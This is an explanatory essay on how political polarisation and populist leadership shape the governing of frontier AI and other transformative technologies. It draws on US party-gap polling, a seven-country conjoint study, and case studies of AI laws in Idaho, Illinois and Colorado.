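# Political polarisation and populist leadership in the governing of transformative technology

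## What do polarisation and populism mean here?

Governments decide who may build a powerful technology, who may use it and who is liable when it does harm. In a democracy, parties compete over these decisions, leaders make some of them personally, and voters can punish politicians for the results. This happened with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century and is happening now with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument over AI is about familiar matters such as jobs, privacy and fraud. Part of it is about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about existential risk are mainly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

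Polarisation (the division of voters and lawmakers into hostile camps) and the rise of populist leaders might both change how well governments make such decisions today. Each term covers several different things, and evidence about one of these often doesn't apply to another.

### Kinds of polarisation

Issue polarisation happens when supporters of different parties move towards opposed positions on a policy question. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, regardless of how much the two sides disagree about policy. Sorting happens when voters move to the party that already matches their views, so the parties draw apart even though overall public opinion stays the same.

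A hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 50 in each American party, shows the effect of sorting. At first, 30 Democrats (60%) and 20 Republicans (40%) want the government to license AI developers. Over the next ten years, ten Republicans who want licences become Democrats, and ten Democrats who oppose them become Republicans. Now 40 Democrats (80%) and 10 Republicans (20%) want licences. The gap between the parties has tripled from 20 to 60 percentage points, even though nobody has changed their mind about licences.

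Scholars have long disagreed about whether this counts as polarisation. Mehlhaff recounts in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* that the political scientist Morris Fiorina accepted in 2005 that the American parties had moved apart, but dismissed the change because most of it came from sorting. Mehlhaff does count it, because he defines polarisation as distance between groups together with agreement inside each group, and sorting increases the agreement. His view seems more useful for understanding lawmaking, because members of Congress answer first to their own party's voters, and how those voters came to agree makes little difference to them.

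Americans' opinions on policy have also moved apart. To measure this separately from party sorting, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, ignored party labels. They took answers to 14 policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and used an algorithm to divide respondents into two groups with answers as similar as possible within each group. For each question, they measured the distance between the groups' average positions on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the distances. The result rose 64%, from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with a long climb between 2008 and 2020 and a slight fall after that. Sorting also increased. According to the University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards*, 30% more of the right-leaning group called themselves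 Republicans in 2024 than in 1988, and 20% more of the left-leaning group called themselves Democrats. The 14 questions covered abortion, family values, health insurance, economic equality and the position of African Americans. None dealt with technology, so the trend is useful background to the politics of AI but provides no evidence about it.

How people feel about the parties is a separate question, called affective polarisation. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard measure, a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers subtract each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. The average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, because people cooled towards the other party without warming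 to their own. In surveys with a live interviewer, the average rating of the opposing party was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). A rating of 26 is cool but some way short of hatred, and people who give it may be thinking more of party leaders and activists than of their neighbours.

Partisans' dislike of each other reaches beyond politics, though. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues report, participants chose between two high-school students for a college scholarship. About 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the other applicant had clearly better grades, the probability of a participant choosing that applicant never exceeded 30%. This affective polarisation can increase even while disagreement over policy shrinks,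 so two parties may agree about a technology and still fail to cooperate on it.

### What a party gap does and does not show

Most polling on AI reports a party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a view. The gap is easy to misread because it can be large even when most supporters of both parties agree. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans wanted the government to test AI models before release, the gap would be 20 points, but a lawmaker from either party could vote for the tests without defying most of their own voters.

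A second poll might find 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in favour, and everybody else against. The gap is 10 points, half that in the first poll, yet most Democrats want the tests and most Republicans do not. Any Republican who votes for them therefore goes against most of the party. Ranking the two polls by their gaps would make the wrong one look more partisan, so the gap means little without the levels of support. Those levels are also uncertain. With 500 respondents from each party, sampling error is about four points either way, so 55% is only just a secure majority.

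Change over time can also be misread, because the gap between two parties can widen while both move in the same direction. If support rises from 60% to 80% in one party and from 50% to 60% in the other, the gap doubles. This is common. On seven of their 14 questions, Young and colleagues found that the two opinion groups moved in the same direction, mostly leftwards, but at different speeds. They reserve the term "true" polarisation for the other seven, where the groups moved in opposite directions.

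### Three definitions of populism

The political scientist Cas Mudde, in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), defined populism as a set of ideas in which society divides into two groups, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and politics ought to express the general will of the people. Its opposites are elitism, which sees the elite as moral and the people as corrupt, and pluralism, which sees society as a collection of groups with different and legitimate wishes. Mudde calls populism a "thin-centred" ideology because it has few ideas of its own and combines easily with fuller ones such as socialism or nationalism. His definition excludes the everyday use of "populist" as an insult for demagogues and for politicians who try to win votes with a tax cut before an election. Mudde argued that the words demagogy and opportunism already cover those cases.

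Under this definition, leaders are populists because of what they argue. Charisma and direct communication with followers help, but Mudde does not require them. His examples include two quite conventional politicians, the Labour prime minister Tony Blair and William Hague, who attacked a "condescending liberal elite" as Conservative leader in the 2001 British election. Bos says in *Populist rhetoric* that scholars now agree on Mudde's definition.

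That overstates it, since Kurt Weyland, who studies Latin American politics, has not joined them. His *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* defines populism as a strategy for winning and keeping power. A dominant, usually charismatic leader draws support directly from a large and mostly unorganised following, with no strong party or other institution in between. Such a leader sees courts and legislatures as obstacles. Because the following may drift away, the leader keeps it loyal through constant conflict with enemies. The book's cases include Juan Perón in Argentina, Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Nayib Bukele in El Salvador and Donald Trump.

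Other scholars focus on how populists perform. Moffitt and Tormey (2014), in *Rethinking Populism*, proposed that populism is a political style. Benjamin Moffitt's *The Global Rise of Populism* identifies the features of that style from 28 leaders around the world: an appeal to the people against the elite, "bad manners" (breaking the conventions of polite political talk), and a show of crisis, breakdown or threat. In Populism Observer's *Interview 11 to Benjamin Moffitt* (2017), he objected that Mudde's approach classes a politician as either populist or not, whereas a style is presumably a matter of degree. Weyland accepts the description as accurate but objects that it covers only outward appearance and neglects how populists govern once they have power.

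Which leaders count as populist depends on the definition. Mudde would include a soft-spoken leader of an old, well-organised party who campaigns against a corrupt establishment in the people's name. Weyland would not, because the leader relies on a party rather than a personal mass following, and Moffitt would not, because the leader lacks the bad manners he considers part of populist style. A domineering president with a devoted personal following who seldom talks about the people and the elite might be a populist for Weyland but not for Mudde. Any study that compares populist governments with others has chosen a definition, and two studies can disagree simply because they chose different ones.

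None of the three definitions requires a particular political programme, so populists can be on the left or the right. Weyland's cases include Fujimori, who promoted market reforms, and Chávez, who reversed such reforms. Mudde traces populism in the United States to the People's Party of the late nineteenth century and associates it traditionally more with Democrats than with Republicans. *Why Populism*, by the sociologist Rogers Brubaker, notes that populist movements have often been on the left in the Americas and on the right in Europe. Populists could also support quite different AI policies. One may cast the owners of AI companies as the corrupt elite, while another may cast the officials and academics who want to regulate those companies in that role.

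Scholars disagree about whether populism is hostile to expertise. Writing for IWM, a research institute in Vienna, Brubaker describes populism as hostile to professional expertise, courts and the mainstream press because they stand between the people and power. If he is right, populists should have particular trouble with a technology that only specialists understand. Mudde doubts that the hostility is general. He cites Canada's Social Credit movement, which wanted the people to set broad aims and experts to devise the means, and he finds a similar trust in experts, along with distrust of politicians, in Silvio Berlusconi and the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. The definition of populism should therefore not assume that it makes catastrophe more likely, which needs to be tested. Populism here has Mudde's plain sense of politics that sets a good, unified people against a corrupt elite and claims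 to speak for the people.

### Disposition, and the technologies in question

A leader's disposition consists of lasting personality traits, beliefs and formative experience, as distinct from the situation the leader faces. Disposition includes appetite for risk and a conviction that foreign rivals cannot keep a bargain. An approaching election or a hostile legislature is part of the situation. The practical test is whether somebody else in the same office, with the same information and under the same pressure, would have chosen differently.

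We need to separate populism from a leader's disposition, and Weyland's definition makes that hard. Weyland describes populist leaders as headstrong and confrontational by nature. He also expects their results to vary more than those of career politicians, from great success to disaster, because many are outsiders with no experience of government. If being headstrong is part of being a populist, finding that populists behave that way tells us little. Mudde's definition allows for cautious populists and reckless pluralists.

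Transformative technology means technology that could alter a whole society's economy, security or chances of survival. Frontier AI is the main case. Nuclear weapons are an older case with a much longer record of leaders' decisions. Pandemics are not a technology, but they present governments with a similar problem: a fast-moving danger, specialist advice that may be wrong, and burdensome measures whose success is hard to see. They are also relevant to biotechnology, which could one day produce a pathogen that causes a pandemic.

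### Three routes from politics to policy

Politics can affect the governance of a technology through what parties propose, what a leader can decide alone, and what the public will support.

Parties write the bills and choose the candidates. Issue polarisation between them is damaging because, as Mehlhaff explains, when two parties' preferences lie far apart, at least one of them will regard any middle ground as surrender. This usually leads to gridlock. When gridlock prevents new laws on a new technology, its developers carry on under whatever rules already exist.

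A leader's own decisions do not need such agreement. Heads of government appoint officials, direct agencies, command armed forces and negotiate with other states, and their disposition can matter most in these decisions. Weyland argues that institutions and circumstances limit how much difference a leader's personal qualities can make, and that strong institutions leave even a determined populist rather little freedom to act.

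Public support affects policy more slowly. Voters rarely draft policy, but politicians can lose votes over a position if voters care enough about it. Parties also influence what voters think. A party cue, meaning information that a party or leader backs or opposes a policy, may shape the views that polls then record as public opinion.

### The American machinery

Most of the evidence on AI comes from the United States, whose institutions give each of these routes an unusual form.

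An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly. It can only direct agencies to use powers that the constitution or an existing statute already grants, and it cannot authorise them to spend money that Congress has withheld. The next president can cancel it with a signature.

A statute lasts longer and is far harder to pass. Most bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but ending debate to allow that vote takes 60 of the 100 senators. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a law on AI normally needs votes from both parties. That is why it matters so much whether a gap between the parties leaves their majorities on the same side or on opposite sides. Some budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote threshold, but Senate rules largely limit them to taxes and spending.

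When Congress does not act, each state may pass its own laws on product safety or consumer protection, and a company that sells nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest large state's laws everywhere. Preemption occurs when a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can bar them from the subject altogether. Support for preemption is therefore a poor guide to how much regulation a politician wants, since one senator may favour it to get a single strong national standard and another to get almost no standard at all. An executive order does not ordinarily cancel a state law by itself, although a president can have the Justice Department challenge the law in court.

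Voters choose each party's candidate for Congress in a primary. Few people vote in primaries, and many districts are so safe for one party that its primary decides who wins the seat. A member in such a district has more to fear from a rival in their own party than from the other party. Campaign spending can increase that fear. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A few wealthy donors with a view on AI can use one to pay for a large advertising campaign in a small primary, even where few voters had thought about AI.

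In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills without opposition votes, and there is no equivalent of the 60-vote threshold. The party gap is also harder to measure outside the United States. Young and colleagues point out that the United States is exceptional in having only two large parties of roughly equal size. In most other countries, a researcher must first decide which parties to compare.

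## Do voters disagree about AI along party lines?

Most American voters in both parties worry about AI and want the government to regulate it. They disagree more about whether the current government can do so, and since 2024 they have begun to disagree about AI companies too. Reports of agreement and of a growing divide can both be right because pollsters ask about four different things: concern about the technology, support for regulation, trust in whoever regulates, and opinions of the companies.

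### The wish for regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) presents a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March 2026. Asked how much the government had done to regulate AI, 65% of respondents said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. The share who said too little was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans. Democrats and Republicans therefore differed by 24 points, although a majority of each gave the same answer. The margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the true Republican share may fall short of a majority. Support for more regulation also extends well beyond pessimists, since 43% of the few respondents who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still said the government had done too little.

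Other pollsters put the question differently. Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 whether the government was doing enough about AI (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The University of Massachusetts Amherst asked people in April 2025 whether they wanted strict regulation (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, a Washington advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about reviewing advanced models before release (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). The latest of these polls covered 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October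 2026 (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers*, 2026).

| Poll | Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–March 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
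| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | Government is not doing enough | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| Balara, for Fox News | May 2026 | The public interest should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| AI Policy Institute, in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram | June 2026 | Government should create a formal review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 2026 | Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 |

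Each row has a majority in both parties, but the gap between the parties ranges from 6 to 29 points. The three widest gaps are on questions about whether the government has done enough or should do more. A Democrat answering such a question in 2026 is judging the Trump administration as well as AI, and a Republican who approves of the administration has a reason to call its efforts sufficient. Questions about what ought to happen that don't involve judging the people in charge have gaps of 12 points or less. So part of the apparent disagreement over regulation is probably disagreement about the president. The comparison is rough because the polls were taken at different times and sampled different groups.

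Eichen and colleagues argue that party has no significant effect on support for strict regulation once they account for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for ideology removes much of the effect party might have. Members of Congress also represent actual constituents, who still show the 12-point gap found before these adjustments.

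### How wording raises agreement

Few people will say they oppose protecting the public interest, so the Fox News question was likely to draw agreement from both parties. Its 80% to 19% result shows that voters rank safeguards above innovation in the abstract. It tells us little about support for any particular law, because respondents who want the public protected can disagree about whether licensing, lawsuits or the companies themselves would do it best.

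The AI Policy Institute's question has a similar weakness. The institute asked about a "formal review process" for leading models before any wide release, without mentioning delay, expense or who would decide. It also did not say whether companies would have to take part. On 2 June, eight days before interviews began, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit models for government review. A Republican thinking of that order and a Democrat thinking of a legal requirement could both say yes, and they would be counted as supporting the same policy.

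Even so, advocacy polls do not always produce higher numbers than neutral ones. The institute's overall figure was 68%, between Annenberg's 65% and Quinnipiac's 74%, though its figure among Republicans was 64%, higher than Annenberg's 53% and Quinnipiac's 59%. Annenberg let people say that the amount of regulation was about right, an easy choice for somebody with no strong view. Quinnipiac offered only "enough" or "not enough", and 18% of Republicans gave no opinion. The advocacy poll is misleading mainly when people cite it as evidence of support for a specific, costly rule.

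Voters tend to agree less when a question includes a trade-off. In a September 2026 POLITICO poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that they nevertheless split over whether it would be acceptable to slow down to reduce that risk if the country might fall behind. Many respondents, especially Trump's voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over China.

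Yet a Fox News poll in December 2025 also mentioned China, and 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development, while only 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead (Balara, 2025). The results probably differ because only POLITICO's question linked slowing down to possibly losing the race. The Fox News question presented caution as a way to manage risks. This explanation is uncertain because nine months and a great deal of AI news separate the two polls. To test it, a pollster would have to randomly assign the two wordings within one sample.

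### Concern about the technology

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their figure fell 9 points from its 2023 level. The Democratic figure rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The parties may be level only temporarily, as Democratic concern overtakes Republican concern.

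Later surveys suggest that voters did divide by party, although each survey asked a different question. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans had some concern about AI, but 49% of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28% of Republicans. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew's question measures whether concern outweighs excitement, while Quinnipiac's measures how strong the concern is, so the parties could tie on the first and differ on the second.

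The gap is smaller on the most serious risk. In the Massachusetts poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most people in each party, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on the government's other priorities. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm.

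Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats, but they are not enthusiastic about it. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that more people in every party group expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it. When Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, 52% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats expected AI to do more harm than good. That 7-point gap is smaller than the 12-point gap between men (49%) and women (61%). Age can also matter more than party. In the May Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. This 22-point gap was larger than the 6-point gap between the parties.

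### Trust in the government as a regulator

Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the US government to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026, the latter of 5,119 adults. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the Republican figure had dropped to 61% and the Democratic figure had risen to 74%.

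The obvious explanation is that Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2024 and Trump in 2026, and people trust regulation less when the other party governs. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. If a change of president moves the two parties by equal amounts in opposite directions, the swing was 14.5 points each way, on top of a general loss of confidence of 5.5 points. The share of the whole sample without confidence rose by about that much, from 62% to 67%.

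In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults that Anderson and Bishop analyse. The new administration had hardly had time to build a record on AI, so many people were probably reacting to who held office. But this question was worded differently from the confidence question, and Pew has no comparable figure from before the election.

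Control of the White House cannot be the whole explanation. Most Republicans lacked confidence in 2026 under a Republican president, just as most Democrats lacked it under Biden. The same March 2025 survey found that 54% of Democrats but only 33% of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. American elections do not decide who runs the EU, so this gap must have some other source, perhaps views about regulation or about Europe. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

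Democrats also had a policy reason to lose confidence. The Trump administration favoured deregulation, so someone who wanted stricter rules could lose confidence in it regardless of party. Pew's data cannot separate dislike of the president from dislike of the policy, because they cover only two surveys and one change of president. Asking people about their own state governments would help, since Democrats run some states and Republicans run others at the same time.

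Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack faith in federal regulation of AI, about the same share as in 2023. A steady national total like this can hide a reversal in which the two parties move in opposite directions. Many Democrats now want more regulation even though they do not trust the government to regulate.

Neither party has won much trust on AI. Political scientists use the term "issue ownership" for the public's habit of trusting one party more on a subject, and the Associated Press-NORC poll shows little issue ownership on AI. About 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue. An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in early March had a similar result, according to The Washington Times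 (2026).

Some polls do show a Democratic lead. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, describes the party's advantage as significant. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll named a party, so many people who trust neither must have chosen one anyway. Such a lead is shallow and may not last through a campaign.

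Annenberg asked people to compare Trump with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap is much larger than any in the table above, but it was the smallest of the eight policy areas tested. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gaps were 75 or 76 points. When a question about AI names two politicians, the answers largely reflect what people think of those politicians.

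### Opinions of AI companies

Republicans and Democrats used to distrust AI companies about equally. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 53% and 65% (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The overall figure stayed at 59%, although the parties had again moved in opposite directions. Elections do not change who owns the companies, so Democrats may have come to associate the industry with an administration that promotes it. They may also have grown more suspicious for unrelated reasons, such as job losses.

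Scores for individual companies lend some support to the first explanation. The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of well-known brands, and The Washington Times (2026) compared its results by party. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans in 2026, while Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, Trump and his defence secretary ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This conflict could explain why Anthropic did not share its rivals' Republican lean. But Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether the conflict changed its reputation.

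Many voters have no settled view of the people leading AI development. When Quinnipiac asked whether those people represented respondents' interests, 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said yes, 35% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats said no, and 56% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats said they did not know enough to judge. The parties differ mostly in how many of their voters have formed an opinion, so leaders of either party could still persuade many people.

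### Working with other countries

Democrats and Republicans are most clearly on opposite sides over international coordination. In the May Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, while a similar share of Republicans chose acting independently. A Republican senator who voted for an AI treaty would be opposing most Republican voters, so advocates of a global agreement on frontier AI cannot rely on the broad support for domestic regulation.

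People seem to be applying the views they already hold on treaties and national sovereignty, which Americans have argued about for a century, so the disagreement may have little to do with AI itself. A seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, supports this. It found that people who favour international cooperation in general, even if it means giving up some sovereignty, also prefer international rules for AI, while others showed essentially no such preference.

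### Does ideology matter elsewhere?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options with varying features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways: whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

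Respondents chose between two proposals. One might have governments write national rules for safety, while the other had firms write international rules for innovation. A computer assigned the features at random, so safety appeared equally often with governments and with firms, and with national and with international rules. If people choose safety proposals more often on average, the safety aim itself must be the reason. The method also avoids the main fault of one-sided polling, because people who like everything on offer have to give something up.

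Choosing between two proposals at a time, people picked safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Government authorship and international scope each had an effect roughly a quarter as large. American respondents favoured safety and government rules but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Supporters of the two parties could be cancelling each other out on that question, as the Fox News figures suggest, but the study does not report American results by party.

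Political ideology made little difference. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people from left to right by their views on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility for welfare. They had predicted that the left would favour government regulation more, but the difference was modest, and left and right had similar preferences on safety. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. This matches the American finding that Democrats can lose trust in the government and still want rules.

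These results do not rule out a party divide, though. The ideology measure covers economics but not nationalism, religion or attachment to a party. Pooling seven countries can also hide a pattern that exists in only one of them, and people in China have no competing parties to follow. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded these respondents.

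People differed more by social position than by ideology. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put about 8.5 points less weight on safety, and about 8.5 points more on government control, than people with none of these advantages. Lawmakers and their advisers mostly belong to the advantaged group, so they may misjudge what voters in their own party want.

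### What people disagree about instead

People's preference for safety over innovation depended most on how risky they thought AI was. The preference was stronger among those who saw AI as a risk to society, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. People on the left or the right can hold these beliefs.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found something similar among people who argue about AI in public. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme, and used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises on the two sides that could not both be true. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations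 about 196.

In debates about existential risk, causal claims made up 29% of the premises but accounted for 40% of the underlying disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the premises and accounted for 26% of the disagreements. Current facts and values each accounted for a smaller share of disagreements than of premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Disputes about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts behind almost half of the disagreements. AI companions were the only topic on which values and definitions seemed to matter more than expected, but the sample was too small to be sure.

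The podcast's guests are mostly experts and people close to the field, and have thought about AI far more than most voters, so the study cannot show that voters reason as they do. It does suggest that the dispute over existential risk did not begin as a clash between left-wing and right-wing values, which would help explain why so many polls find majorities in both parties on the same side.

Beliefs about danger can still become partisan. If Democrats come to see AI as much more dangerous than Republicans do, party will affect support for regulation through perceived risk, even where ideology has no direct effect. The 21-point gap between the parties in the share who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned suggests that this may already be happening. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based on forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity, which evidence about the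 technology would do less to settle.

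## How does a new technology become a partisan issue?

When a technology is new, neither party has a position on it. Lawmakers can vote with the other party at little risk, because their voters, donors and leaders have not yet made any demands on the issue. Party conflict usually starts when somebody proposes a specific law, because it will resemble something the parties already argue about, such as business regulation or racial discrimination. Interest groups organise for and against it, and party leaders choose a side. Voters then learn which view goes with their party, and after that a lawmaker who votes with the other party risks losing a primary. State laws on AI provide the best evidence about the early steps, while climate change has a much longer record of the later ones.

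### Four triggers

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators and traced how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed laws on AI between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger party conflict over a new issue.

A new technology can become a partisan issue because of how people define the problem. If a computer program rejects job applicants without explanation, a critic can object to the secrecy or to possible racial discrimination. Both parties dislike secrecy, but they have fought over racial discrimination for decades. The choice of policy can also divide the parties. Requiring employers to tell applicants about the program is a small burden, but a licence requirement or a ban revives the old argument about the size of government.

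Witnesses can also make an issue partisan. When a civil rights group and a chamber of commerce testify on opposite sides, members of each party can see where their usual allies stand, which they cannot learn from a computer science professor's testimony. The last trigger is the policy subsystem that the issue joins, meaning the settled set of lawmakers, agencies, interest groups and ideas around one policy area. Insurance, for example, has its own regulators, trade associations and consumer groups, and the parties have familiar positions on it. A bill about AI in insurance brings in the same groups and party positions.

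AI had no policy subsystem of its own in these years, so a bill's supporters had some choice about where to put it. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping": pursuing a goal in whichever policy area offers the best political prospects. Political scientists already used "venue shopping" to describe choosing between institutions, such as going to court instead of the legislature. A subsystem shopper can stay in the same legislature and move the issue to a different policy area. Someone who wants to restrict facial recognition might present the bill as a matter of policing, schools or privacy, and each choice brings in different allies and opponents.

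### How the triggers worked in three states

Idaho's 2019 bill covered software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that algorithms could bring racial bias into these decisions. One representative denied that any such bias existed, and a spokesman for the state's criminal defence lawyers said the problem was theoretical compared with the real unfairness of making defendants pay for their release.

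The supporters then changed their argument. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. After the bill narrowly passed committee, legislators removed the requirement to prove an absence of bias and kept the public's right to inspect the software's documents, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously.

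The bill appealed to legislators for reasons besides transparency. The American Bail Coalition, a trade body for companies that insure bail, helped to draft it. The coalition's members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so Republicans were hearing an established industry ask for regulation. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because it broadened the subject from criminal justice to the government's use of AI in general.

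In Illinois, a 2019 law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties and the Chamber of Commerce supported it. Two years later, legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of their applicants, interviewees and hires to the state if they let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water" because it involved no fee or certification. A small group of Republicans in each chamber still voted against it, and some legislators objected to the burden on small businesses. The cause of the split is uncertain because the amendment addressed a different problem from the original law and used a different policy tool.

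Colorado allows a closer comparison because its legislature passed two AI laws a year apart. The 2021 law required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against.

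The 2022 law stopped police forces and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition systems while a working group developed rules. All six academics who gave evidence supported the bill, and the association of police chiefs also wanted a pause. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying. This time Republicans were divided, and some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted yes.

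The policy tool cannot explain the difference in Colorado, because a halt on purchases is harsher than unenforced self-testing. Jacobson and colleagues emphasise the academics, the weak opposition and the inclusion of schools, which moved the debate away from the usual argument about crime. The target of each law may also have mattered. Idaho's law and the facial recognition law restricted public bodies, and a Republican who dislikes regulating business may be glad to limit what the government can do to citizens. Nobody can say how much each trigger contributed, because there are so few cases and several triggers often changed together.

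### Agreement about risks, disagreement about remedies

Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Of those who replied, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks not too difficult to address. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties.

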